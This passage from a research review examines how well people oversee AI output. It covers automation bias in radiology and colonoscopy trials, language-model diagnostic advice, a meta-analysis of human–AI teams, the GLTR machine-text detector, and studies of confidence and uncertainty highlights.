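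A smaller experiment with brain scans did include unaided readings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how nine readers responded to false AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience protected the most senior readers completely here but only partly in the mammography study. With so few readers per group, one reader could account for much of the difference.

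Cancers that an AI fails to mark may be more dangerous than its false marks. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when reading alone, but only 39% when reading with the AI. These professionals, doing their own job, failed in the same way as the students who missed gauge readings. However, the study had few readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

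*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This percentage doesn't show whether the AI increased or reduced errors overall. For example, if the AI had cut total errors from 100 to 40, and 18 of those 40 came from following it, the share would be 45% even though the clinicians made far fewer errors with its help.

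Doctors can also give too little weight to good advice. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, yet seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a talk by the study's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar, attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the model's output too little weight. AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the model's prediction was confident, and it did harm when the prediction was uncertain.

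It is also unclear whether doctors defer to machines more than to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an "AI system" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice that is hard to check.

### The MASAI trial

By the 2020s the software had improved, and a Swedish trial used it differently. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious places on the images, according to Lund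 University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results. The main question was about interval cancers, which doctors diagnose in the roughly two years after a screening that did not detect them. These are the best available count of what screening missed. The first row of this table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez reports:

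| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and, unlike the American centres that adopted CAD, did not wrongly recall a larger share of healthy women.

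The trial recorded 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). Lund University described this in its headline as fewer missed cancers. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was not much worse, which they defined as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. Their confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that standard. Gommers said that the trial was too small to show superiority on this measure (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

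Most of the rise in the third row of the table comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share would still have risen from about 74% to 78%. The value of finding those extra cancers depends on how many would ever have harmed the women, and MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

### Why MASAI went better than the early software

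A current system gave radiologists better marks than CAD did. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports a test in which radiologists found 86% of cancers with the system and 83% without it, and correctly cleared 79% of healthy cases instead of 77%. Because both figures improved, d′ rose from about 1.69 to 1.89, whereas it stayed flat in the same calculation for CAD. Reading took about as long with the system as without it.

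MASAI also used the AI to decide which examinations a second radiologist should read, guidance that early CAD users did not have. The 44% reduction in readings means that one radiologist read about 88% of the examinations and two read the other 12%, since reading an examination once instead of twice halves its readings. In a separate cohort, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the same was true in Sweden, roughly one woman in 20 in the double-read group had a cancer for the radiologists to find, compared with one in 1,000 in the single-read group.

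The lower workload may also have helped, since the aviation research suggests that people check automation less when they are busy. MASAI did not test this, because no group had only the marks or only the sorting. The early CAD studies were observational and came from a country where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so any explanation of why MASAI did better involves some guesswork.

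The sorting has a weakness: in the same separate cohort, only 45% of interval cancers got the top score. The other 55% would have gone to a single radiologist who could see the lower score, which makes errors of omission likely. MASAI's overall interval cancer rate suggests that any such errors did not outweigh the benefits, but the trial did not report how often radiologists overlooked something because of a low score.

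The software can also be used without influencing the radiologists' own readings. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. Any examination the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading was superior to conventional reading. This approach can't save as much work, because two people still read every mammogram.

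### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

Colonoscopy has a similar visual aid. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel, and software highlights possible polyps as they appear on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which the AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Another trial, of 1,058 patients, found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1%.

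Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

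The study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so a change in the patients, the season or the running of the clinics could have lowered the rate. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less patient without the software rather than less skilled, and that could wear off within weeks. Three months is too short to tell. Sánchez, whose literature search found no other direct evidence on loss of skill, treats the result as an early signal.

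If the loss is real, whether patients are worse off overall depends on how often doctors use the AI. The gain of 14.4 points from the larger trial result offsets the loss of 6 points when doctors use AI in about 29% of examinations. With the smaller gain of 8.8 points, the break-even point is about 41%. These estimates are rough because they combine numbers from different countries and assume that the gains last, but they suggest that occasional use could be worse than none.

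### Wrong advice from a language model

A doctor can inspect the place that a mark on an image points to, but checking a language model's diagnosis, written in fluent prose, may take as much thought as making one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4, then a leading model. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 barely changed the physicians' scores, even though the model alone scored 92%.

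*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested the opposite danger, that physicians would follow wrong advice. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

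Physicians given advice without planted errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received advice without planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three cases, the gap in reasoning scores on those cases would be about 23 points, twice the overall gap.

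The training did not make these physicians immune to bad AI advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. The paper attributes the whole gap to automation bias, which this design can't establish.

Together, the medical trials fit Sánchez's hypothesis that aids help when the task is narrow and the doctor can easily check the output, as with a mark on an image, and help less when checking means redoing the reasoning. However, the mammography readers who followed wrong ratings had the image in front of them, so people may not check an output even when they can.

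Larger reviews of AI in medicine are inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies that compared clinicians with and without a model. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and their pooled estimate was too imprecise to show whether the models improved or reduced it (risk ratio 1.59, confidence interval 0.08 to 32.74). *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies covering all kinds of AI, found that most reported benefits, but they usually relied on short-term measures of task performance rather than patient outcomes.

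### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. The experiments came from 74 papers, found in a search covering January 2020 to June 2023. Each study had to report how well humans and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The paper expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

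| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where humans were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
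| The same, for creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People did better with AI help than alone, but on average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Effects varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular tool's effect.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference to whether combining them helped. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. As in the broken-leg problem, somebody who is weak at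 a task can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

Adding the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Assigning people and AI separate parts of the task in advance might make a difference, but only three of the experiments did this, which is too few to tell.

This is a concern for human oversight, because AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks than they did in June 2023. The JAMA essay reported by Medical Economics concludes that doctors assigned to correct a superior AI's errors are likely to make its performance worse. (One of its authors, Vinod Khosla, has investments in OpenAI.) The meta-analysis supports this for average performance, but such an average can count a fatal overdose the same as a trivial error.

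Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the original experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included any condition with such feedback. When people had AI explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval for that estimate is wide and includes zero.

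None of those studies varied feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. Feedback is also scarce in real checking work. A screening radiologist may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer, and a rater who approves a false answer may never learn of the mistake.

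## Did colouring words by probability help people recognise machine-written text?

GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room) is a web tool that colours each word of a text by how well a language model could have predicted it. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented the tool as a way for non-experts to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. At the time, GPT-2, OpenAI's newest text generator, could already produce passable news stories. In a small experiment, students judged 54.2% of texts correctly without the colours and 72.3% with them. Using similar colours to find factual or coding errors is a separate problem.

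### How the colouring works

GLTR assumes that machines favour likely words more than people do. A language model gives every token a probability, and software then picks one. If it picks strictly by those probabilities, it occasionally chooses an odd word that can derail the sentences after it, so developers usually favour likely words. One way is top-k sampling, which chooses only among the k most probable tokens. Another is to lower the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier when it is below 1. People have no such restriction and often use a word that a model would have ranked in the hundreds.

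To look for this difference, GLTR runs a detection model over the finished text. The public version offered the smallest GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. At each position, the model ranks all the words that could appear there, and GLTR colours the actual word by its rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000, and purple for anything lower.

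Suppose a person writes "The old baker opened the shop at dawn and hummed a polka". With invented ranks, the words after "The old" might look like this:

| Word | baker | opened | the | shop | at | dawn | and | hummed | a | polka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 340 | 62 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 1,900 | 2 | 210 |
| Colour | red | yellow | green | green | green | yellow | green | purple | green | red |

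Half of the ten words are green. A machine might continue the same opening with "man opened the door and looked at the young woman". If "opened" ranks 24th, "young" ranks 30th and the other words rank in the top ten, eight words are green, two are yellow and none are red or purple.

Real texts differ less than these two sentences do. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured human writing with five open models and found that only about 18% of tokens fell outside the ten the model ranked most likely. Most of the page is therefore green whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the reader has to notice whether it has slightly more red and purple than a machine would produce.

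GLTR uses three tests: the word's rank among the model's predictions, its probability, and the entropy of the predictions. The tool can show a word's probability as a fraction of the top prediction's. If the top prediction is "door" at 0.30 and "shop" has 0.03, then "shop" scores 0.1. Entropy is low where the model gives most of the probability to a few words, and many such positions hint that a machine wrote the text. Charts above the text show the distribution of all three measures.

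### What software could do with the same numbers

Before testing people, Gehrmann and colleagues gave these measures to a simple classifier. They took 50 articles from each of six sources. The three machine sources were GPT-2 at two settings and Heliograf, the Washington Post's program for local sports and election reports. The human sources were the New York Times, scientific abstracts and children's books. They trained the classifier on four sources and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising a source it had seen before.

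The researchers measured the classifier's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it rates a random machine-written text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.87 using the share of words in each of GLTR's four rank-based colours, 0.71 using the words' average probability, and 0.63 using word counts alone. Ranks probably worked better than probabilities because the model's most probable word always ranks first, even when its probability is low.

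These conditions favoured GLTR because the detection model was a small version of the model that generated two-thirds of the machine texts. But BERT, which generated none of them, did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.85 for the four colours.

### The experiment with 35 students

The participants were volunteers from a university course on language processing. Each student saw five texts without colours and had 90 seconds to judge whether each was real. After a brief tutorial that showed one human and one machine text in colour, they judged five more texts with the colours on. Each round contained two texts by GPT-2, one by Heliograf and two from the New York Times. The researchers randomised which texts each student saw in which round, so easier texts are unlikely to explain the improvement.

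Gehrmann and colleagues describe the first-round accuracy of 54.2% as barely above chance. In fact it was below what a student could get without reading, because three of the five texts were fake and calling everything fake would have scored 60%. The students leaned the other way and trusted 56% of the texts. They trusted Heliograf's articles more often than GPT-2's, by 68.6% to 51.4%. (These trust rates imply an accuracy of about 47% rather than 54.2%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong or leaves out some answers.)

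Some of the improvement may therefore have come from greater suspicion, which raises accuracy when most texts are fake. But suspicion alone could have raised the students' accuracy to only about 60%. The remaining 12 points or so seem to have come from getting better at telling fake texts from real ones.

Practice or the tutorial, rather than the colours, may explain part of the gain. Every student saw the uncoloured texts first, the tutorial came between the rounds, and no group did the second round without colours.

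Later experiments suggest that practice and teaching were not the main cause. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), Czech speakers who judged 17 pairs of texts without learning which answers were right showed no significant improvement. Teaching has also had small effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites research in which training raised people's accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. This comparison is loose because GPT-3 text was harder to recognise than GPT-2 text, but I'd still expect a good part of GLTR's gain to remain in a study with a proper control group.

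The colours should also help because they show word ranks, which readers can't get by reading. Restricting a generator to likely words makes its text more fluent, which fools people, but also more predictable and so easier for software to detect. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment in which automatic detection worked best on the texts that fooled people.

Only 42.1% of the students said that the colours made them more accurate, and 37.1% that they found fakes faster. This is weak evidence against the tool, because people are poor judges of which aids help them. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) asked 36 people to predict a detector's verdicts before and after they studied explanations of its other verdicts. Participants gave the highest ratings to LIME, which shows the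 ten most influential words, but it lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 64.4%. Two other methods made no significant difference.

A bigger gap in the GLTR study is that it did not measure over-reliance. Some human texts are nearly all green, such as a famous speech that appears many times in the detection model's training data. A student who trusts the colours will call that speech fake, perhaps after recognising it as real without them. Gehrmann and colleagues did not report separate results for texts where the colours were misleading. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), another survey, notes that GLTR flags machine text easily but makes it hard to be confident that a text is *not* from a machine.

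### Did the person add anything?

If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.87 corresponds to about 79% accuracy on the students' mixture of real and fake texts. The students got 72.3% with the same kind of information. The students and the classifier judged different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a person looking at the colours did better than software counting them.

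People can still be useful if they notice when a detector is wrong. Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ExaGPT* with four annotators who had a background in language processing. The annotators saw a detector's verdicts, half of which were wrong, along with the evidence for each, and judged whether each verdict was right.

| Evidence shown | Correct judgements about the verdict |
|---|---|
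| Similar passages from known human and machine texts | 61.5% |
| Statistics of the kind GLTR uses | 57.3% |
| Overlap with text that a model had regenerated | 53.1% |
| Importance scores for individual words | 47.9% |

Each figure comes from 96 judgements, so the top two differ by only four answers. The result for GLTR's statistics is consistent with guessing, yet a classifier trained on those statistics had an AUC of about 0.98 on texts by ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the annotators were equally good at recognising right and wrong verdicts, letting them overrule the classifier would have reduced accuracy to about 57%.

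An earlier study, *Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), had a better result. Twelve researchers judged scientific abstracts with and without a tool that charted features such as sentence similarity and punctuation. The order of the conditions varied between participants, which avoids the main flaw in the GLTR experiment. The tool raised accuracy by about 7%, but it also showed verdicts from four detectors, so the charts may not explain the improvement.

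The researchers in that study were more accurate alone than when they had to pick one of the detectors' verdicts without seeing the text. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combining people and AI tends to help when the people are the better judges. Weng and colleagues also noticed that participants looked for explanations that supported their first judgement, even when the tool showed that the features they cited had contributed little.

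### When green stopped meaning "machine"

How well GLTR's rule works depends on the generator's settings. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, generated text with one model, Llama-3.2-3B, under 37 settings. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each position. GLTR would colour much of a low-perplexity text green.

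| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Machine, temperature 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Machine, temperature 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Human | 14.3 |
| Machine, temperature 1.0 | 38.1 |

The students in the GLTR study saw GPT-2 texts written at a temperature of 0.7, where machine text is much more predictable than human text. At 1.0, human text is more predictable, so a reader who has learned that green means "machine" will tend to mistake human text for machine text and vice versa. Automatic detectors made the same mistake. Under some settings their AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.01, meaning they almost always ranked machine text as more human than human text.

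GLTR's statistics can still detect text from newer models, but the detection rate varies widely between models. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran GLTR as an automatic detector, with a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of human texts. It caught 66.6% of GPT-2's texts, 81.4% of ChatGPT's, 53.7% of GPT-4's and 35.4% of those from MPT, an open model. Across all the detectors they tested, penalising a generator for repeating itself cut detection by up to 38 percentage points.

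The colours also depend on the detection model. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran two models over the same human-written news report from January 2026. The share of tokens outside the model's ten most likely predictions was 24.6% with the older GPT2-XL and 14.8% with the newer Qwen2-7B. The better a model predicts language, the more of a human-written text it colours green, so a reader used to one model's colours will misjudge text coloured by another.

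Software can adapt more easily than people because it can learn new thresholds for each model. Classifiers that used only average predictability and variety of wording reached a mean AUC of about 0.97 in the same study, over 1.8 million machine texts. GLTR's premise that word statistics can reveal machine-written text was correct, at least under common settings. Its weakness was relying on people to read those statistics from colours with fixed cut-offs.

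### Readers without a display

Most people who have no aid are close to guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, who recognised machine-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time. Some people are much better than this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge articles of up to 1,000 words, half by people and half by leading models of the time. The first 60 articles gave these results:

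| Readers | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely used language models, or not for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 |
| Five who often used them for writing | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 |

The five frequent users then judged 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. No one had trained them or told them which answers were right.

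The less experienced readers often treated any fancy or rare word as a sign of a machine, which is the reverse of GLTR's rule. The frequent users knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. A word like "testament" points to a machine because models use it so often across many texts. GLTR might well colour it green, but the colour can't show this overuse because it reflects only how the word ranks against the alternatives at that position.

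Five people are too few to show that frequent use reliably produces this skill, especially as the researchers chose four of them for their similarity to an early top scorer. The vote also hides how badly one of the five did, catching only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those the model had disguised. The method is slow, since a vote needs five judgements and each took about four to eight minutes, based on pay of $2 per article and $15 to $30 an hour.

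Discussion may be another way to combine readers' judgements. *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which groups were 10% to 15% more accurate than individuals.

Feedback is the best-tested way to improve an individual's accuracy. Milička and colleagues randomly assigned 254 people to learn the right answer either after each pair of texts or only at the end. Those given immediate feedback averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for the others. This 9.7-point gain is smaller than GLTR's 18 points, but random assignment makes its cause much clearer.

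Feedback also improved calibration. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and at the top of the confidence scale they were right less than half the time. Part of the problem was that people tended to assume, wrongly, that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Feedback weakened this habit.

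By late 2026, readers no longer needed any of these methods for ordinary detection. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose models a single text and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. This matched Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors. Machine rewrites of human ideas were harder to detect, and the best model identified the prose as machine-written in about 81% of them. Unlike GLTR, these models give a verdict and explain it in plain words, quoting the text.

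## Do confidence scores and uncertainty highlights help people find errors?

Confidence scores are meant to show people which AI answers to trust and which to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that a score can do this without improving people's decisions.

The 72 participants looked at eight facts about a person in the 1994 American census, such as age and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more. For each, they gave their own answer, saw information from an AI model, and chose between their answer and the model's. For half of the participants, the information included a confidence score in the form "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. The scores were well calibrated. The model was right on 75% of these cases,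 and participants alone were right 65% of the time.

Participants who saw the model's confidence score switched to the model's answer more often when the score was above 80%. Those who didn't see the score switched about equally often at every level of confidence. But the final decisions were about as accurate with the score as without it.

The likely reason is that participants could not do better than the model when its confidence score was low. Overruling the model in such cases improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on them. Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. When the model's confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, so their extra trust changed few decisions.

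Some participants knew that their model could not use marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, but this made no clear difference. That model was only slightly less accurate than the one that used all eight facts (83% against 84% in ordinary testing), so knowing marital status gave people little advantage over it.

These participants could not look anything up, but overseers often can. A low score could help even a rater who is no better than the model at answering from memory, if it leads the rater to check a reliable source.

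### Two ways to highlight code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three pieces of code written by Codex, an OpenAI model. All three contained errors, and the programmers had up to ten minutes to fix each one. Every programmer worked on one piece with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

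For each task, the researchers had earlier asked six other programmers to fix the same code, and highlighted as likely edits the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The researchers set the probability threshold so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text (205 characters for low probability and 203 for likely edits).

The two methods marked very different things. In a task about writing numbers in base 7, the code wrongly added a "0" to the end of every result. The edit highlighting marked only that "0", while the probability highlighting marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". The probability highlighting also tended to mark new variable names, which have low probability because a programmer can call a variable almost anything.

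| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights. They were also faster with the edit highlights than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed look large but could be due to chance (p = 0.145), partly because the sample was small (30 people) and many ran out of time.

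The programmers were selective about which highlights they acted on. They left 53.5% of the likely-edit tokens unchanged without highlights, but only 35.3% with them. Highlighting barely affected the low-probability tokens, of which they left 76.8% unchanged without highlights and 73.9% with them. One participant said of the low-probability highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

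The edit highlights were close to an answer key, since they came from people who had already fixed the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits in code that nobody has fixed yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on records of what programmers change, but they did not test one. Their experiment shows how useful highlights could be if a tool could predict edits accurately.

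Even useful highlights can miss an error. In the base 7 task, deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed in one unusual case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit highlights submitted this incomplete fix, compared with three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit highlights weren't clearly more likely to make the mistake, but they submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes with probability highlights and 7.5 with none. The groups are too small to show whether the highlights made programmers stop looking for other errors.

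### When low probability does mark the error

Token probability worked much better in an experiment on shopping for cars. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to use a search tool that ran on a language model to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment without highlights, people using this tool took about half as long as those using an ordinary search engine. But on a question the model tended to get wrong, only 47% of them chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

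A second experiment tested highlights on 120 people. The software coloured only the measurements in each answer, such as a car's length. One group saw red on measurements with a token probability of 50% or less and green on the rest, a second group saw only the red, and a third saw no colours. On the question where the model tended to err, accuracy was 58% with both colours, 53% with red only and 26% with neither. On the two easier questions, the three groups did about equally well.

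The colour highlights worked by prompting people to query the model again. Among people who first asked the model for the whole comparison, those who saw the highlights sent a meaningful follow-up query in 5 of 24 cases on the preceding easy question and in 15 of 31 on the hard one. Without highlights, only 2 of 19 people did so on either question.

The researchers set up the test in a way that favoured the highlights. They used hidden instructions to give the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard question. That first answer was therefore likely to be wrong and highlighted in red, and a second query was likely to return the right numbers. Even so, more than 40% of the people with highlights chose the wrong car. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake, or assign a high probability to a wrong number, which would then be highlighted in green.

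This result is compatible with the failure of the same kind of signal in code. In the car experiment, the researchers made low probability coincide with errors. They also coloured only measurements, which avoided most of the unlikely but harmless tokens that were highlighted in the code. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that token uncertainty does not always match correctness, particularly when a model is working from material in its prompt. Combining signals from several tokens with the model's internal states was a more robust way to detect when a whole response was unreliable.

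### Whole answer, reasoning step or single word

A score for a whole answer doesn't help a reader find the error, while colouring every word may be too much to take in. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. Its 192 participants were mostly university graduates, and none had medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model that got four of them wrong. Participants could follow links in the model's answers or search the web before deciding.

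All four groups of 48 saw the same answers, written in advance by GPT-4o-mini. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a red bar whose length showed the uncertainty estimate the model gave for the whole answer when prompted. A third saw a diagram linking the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The model also supplied these percentages, which the researchers then adjusted with a published method.

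The last group saw less probable words shaded in darker red, and could set a threshold to hide the fainter shading. For words of several tokens, the software used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A name with token probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95 would get a probability of about 0.55 and an uncertainty of 45%. Using only the least likely token would have given an uncertainty of 80% and much darker shading.

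| Uncertainty shown for | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

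None of the displays improved accuracy significantly, and all three groups that saw uncertainty scored slightly below the group that saw none. With 48 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five points in either direction. The last two columns are rough calculations from the group averages, counting agreement as the positive response.

Villavicencio and colleagues found that colouring words significantly increased people's overall agreement with the AI. Agreement rose both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and there was no significant change in how well people told right answers from wrong ones. They suggest the colours provided local reassurance. Most words in a text are easy for a language model to predict, as GLTR's mostly green pages showed, so a wrong answer may have only a few dark patches, and the rest may look as if it has passed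 a check.

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced people's checking instead. People who saw it clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without an uncertainty display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. People who feel less sure would normally be expected to check more, so the diagram may have seemed like a form of checking. Twelve people in this group later explained why they hadn't verified answers, compared with four or five in each of the other two groups with uncertainty displays. One wrote that the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

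The drop in checking did not clearly reduce accuracy, perhaps because checking didn't help much. These questions were hard to answer even with a search engine. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right. When a source gives a clear answer, losing almost half of the link clicks could reduce accuracy more.

The experiment can't show which level of detail is best, because the three displays also differed in how the researchers estimated and drew uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that real systems differ in the same ways, and that using one method for all three would have made some displays artificially bad. They checked that the displays for each answer did not obviously conflict, but deliberately did not pick answers for which the uncertainty estimates were good, so participants may have had little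 useful information whichever display they saw.

### Doubt expressed in words

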